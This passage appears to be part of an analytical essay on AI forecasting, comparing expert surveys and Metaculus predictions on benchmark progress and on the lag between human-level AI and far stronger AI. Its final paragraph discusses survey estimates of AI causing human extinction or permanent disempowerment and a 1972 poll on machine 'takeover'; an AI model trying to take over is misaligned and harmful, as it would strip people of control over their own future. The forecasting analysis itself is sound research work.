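The institute's experts have underestimated some near-term progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test. Later scores could be lower because the problems change over time, but the experts clearly expected progress to be slower than it was. The panel did better on METR's time horizon. It expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, and a model had reached 3.1 hours by May.

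### The spread of opinion and its drift

The spread is the most useful information in these answers. In 2016, the middle half of respondents gave a probability of 1% to 25% that vastly better AI would arrive within two years of HLMI. In mid-2025, the middle half of the combined Metaculus forecast put the lag between 8 months and 10 years, with a 12% chance of more than 50 years. A forecaster who gives a lag of exactly one year, or exactly thirty, is therefore much more confident than the people who answered these questions.

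Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the median answers about the lag didn't change. One explanation is that researchers learned a lot from ChatGPT and GPT-4 about when HLMI might arrive, but almost nothing about what happens afterwards. Another is that researchers had no worked-out view of the lag and chose round numbers. The AI Futures Project thinks most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI, which fits the second explanation.

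Metaculus shows no clear trend either. The median answer to casens's question fell from 42 months in November 2024 to 30 in mid-2025, then rose to 33 by October. Over the same year, the median for an oracle rose from about 20 months to 22. The number of people answering the first question grew from 283 to 332, so some of the movement may come from newcomers. A panel avoids this problem by asking the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs one on AI's effect on society, and could do the same for the lag.

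None of these answers comes with reasons others could test, such as a value for the returns to research or the number of robots AI would need. The 2023 survey came closest by asking how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought slower falls in the cost of computing would have had the largest effect, and less work by researchers one of the smallest. That fits the view that extra AI researchers would soon run short of chips. But so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

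The surveys also ask about superintelligence or faster technology, not about when AI could take over. Grace and colleagues did ask for the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. That estimate depends on whether AI would try to take over as well as whether it could. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines. About half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial, but he too asked about the risk, not the date.
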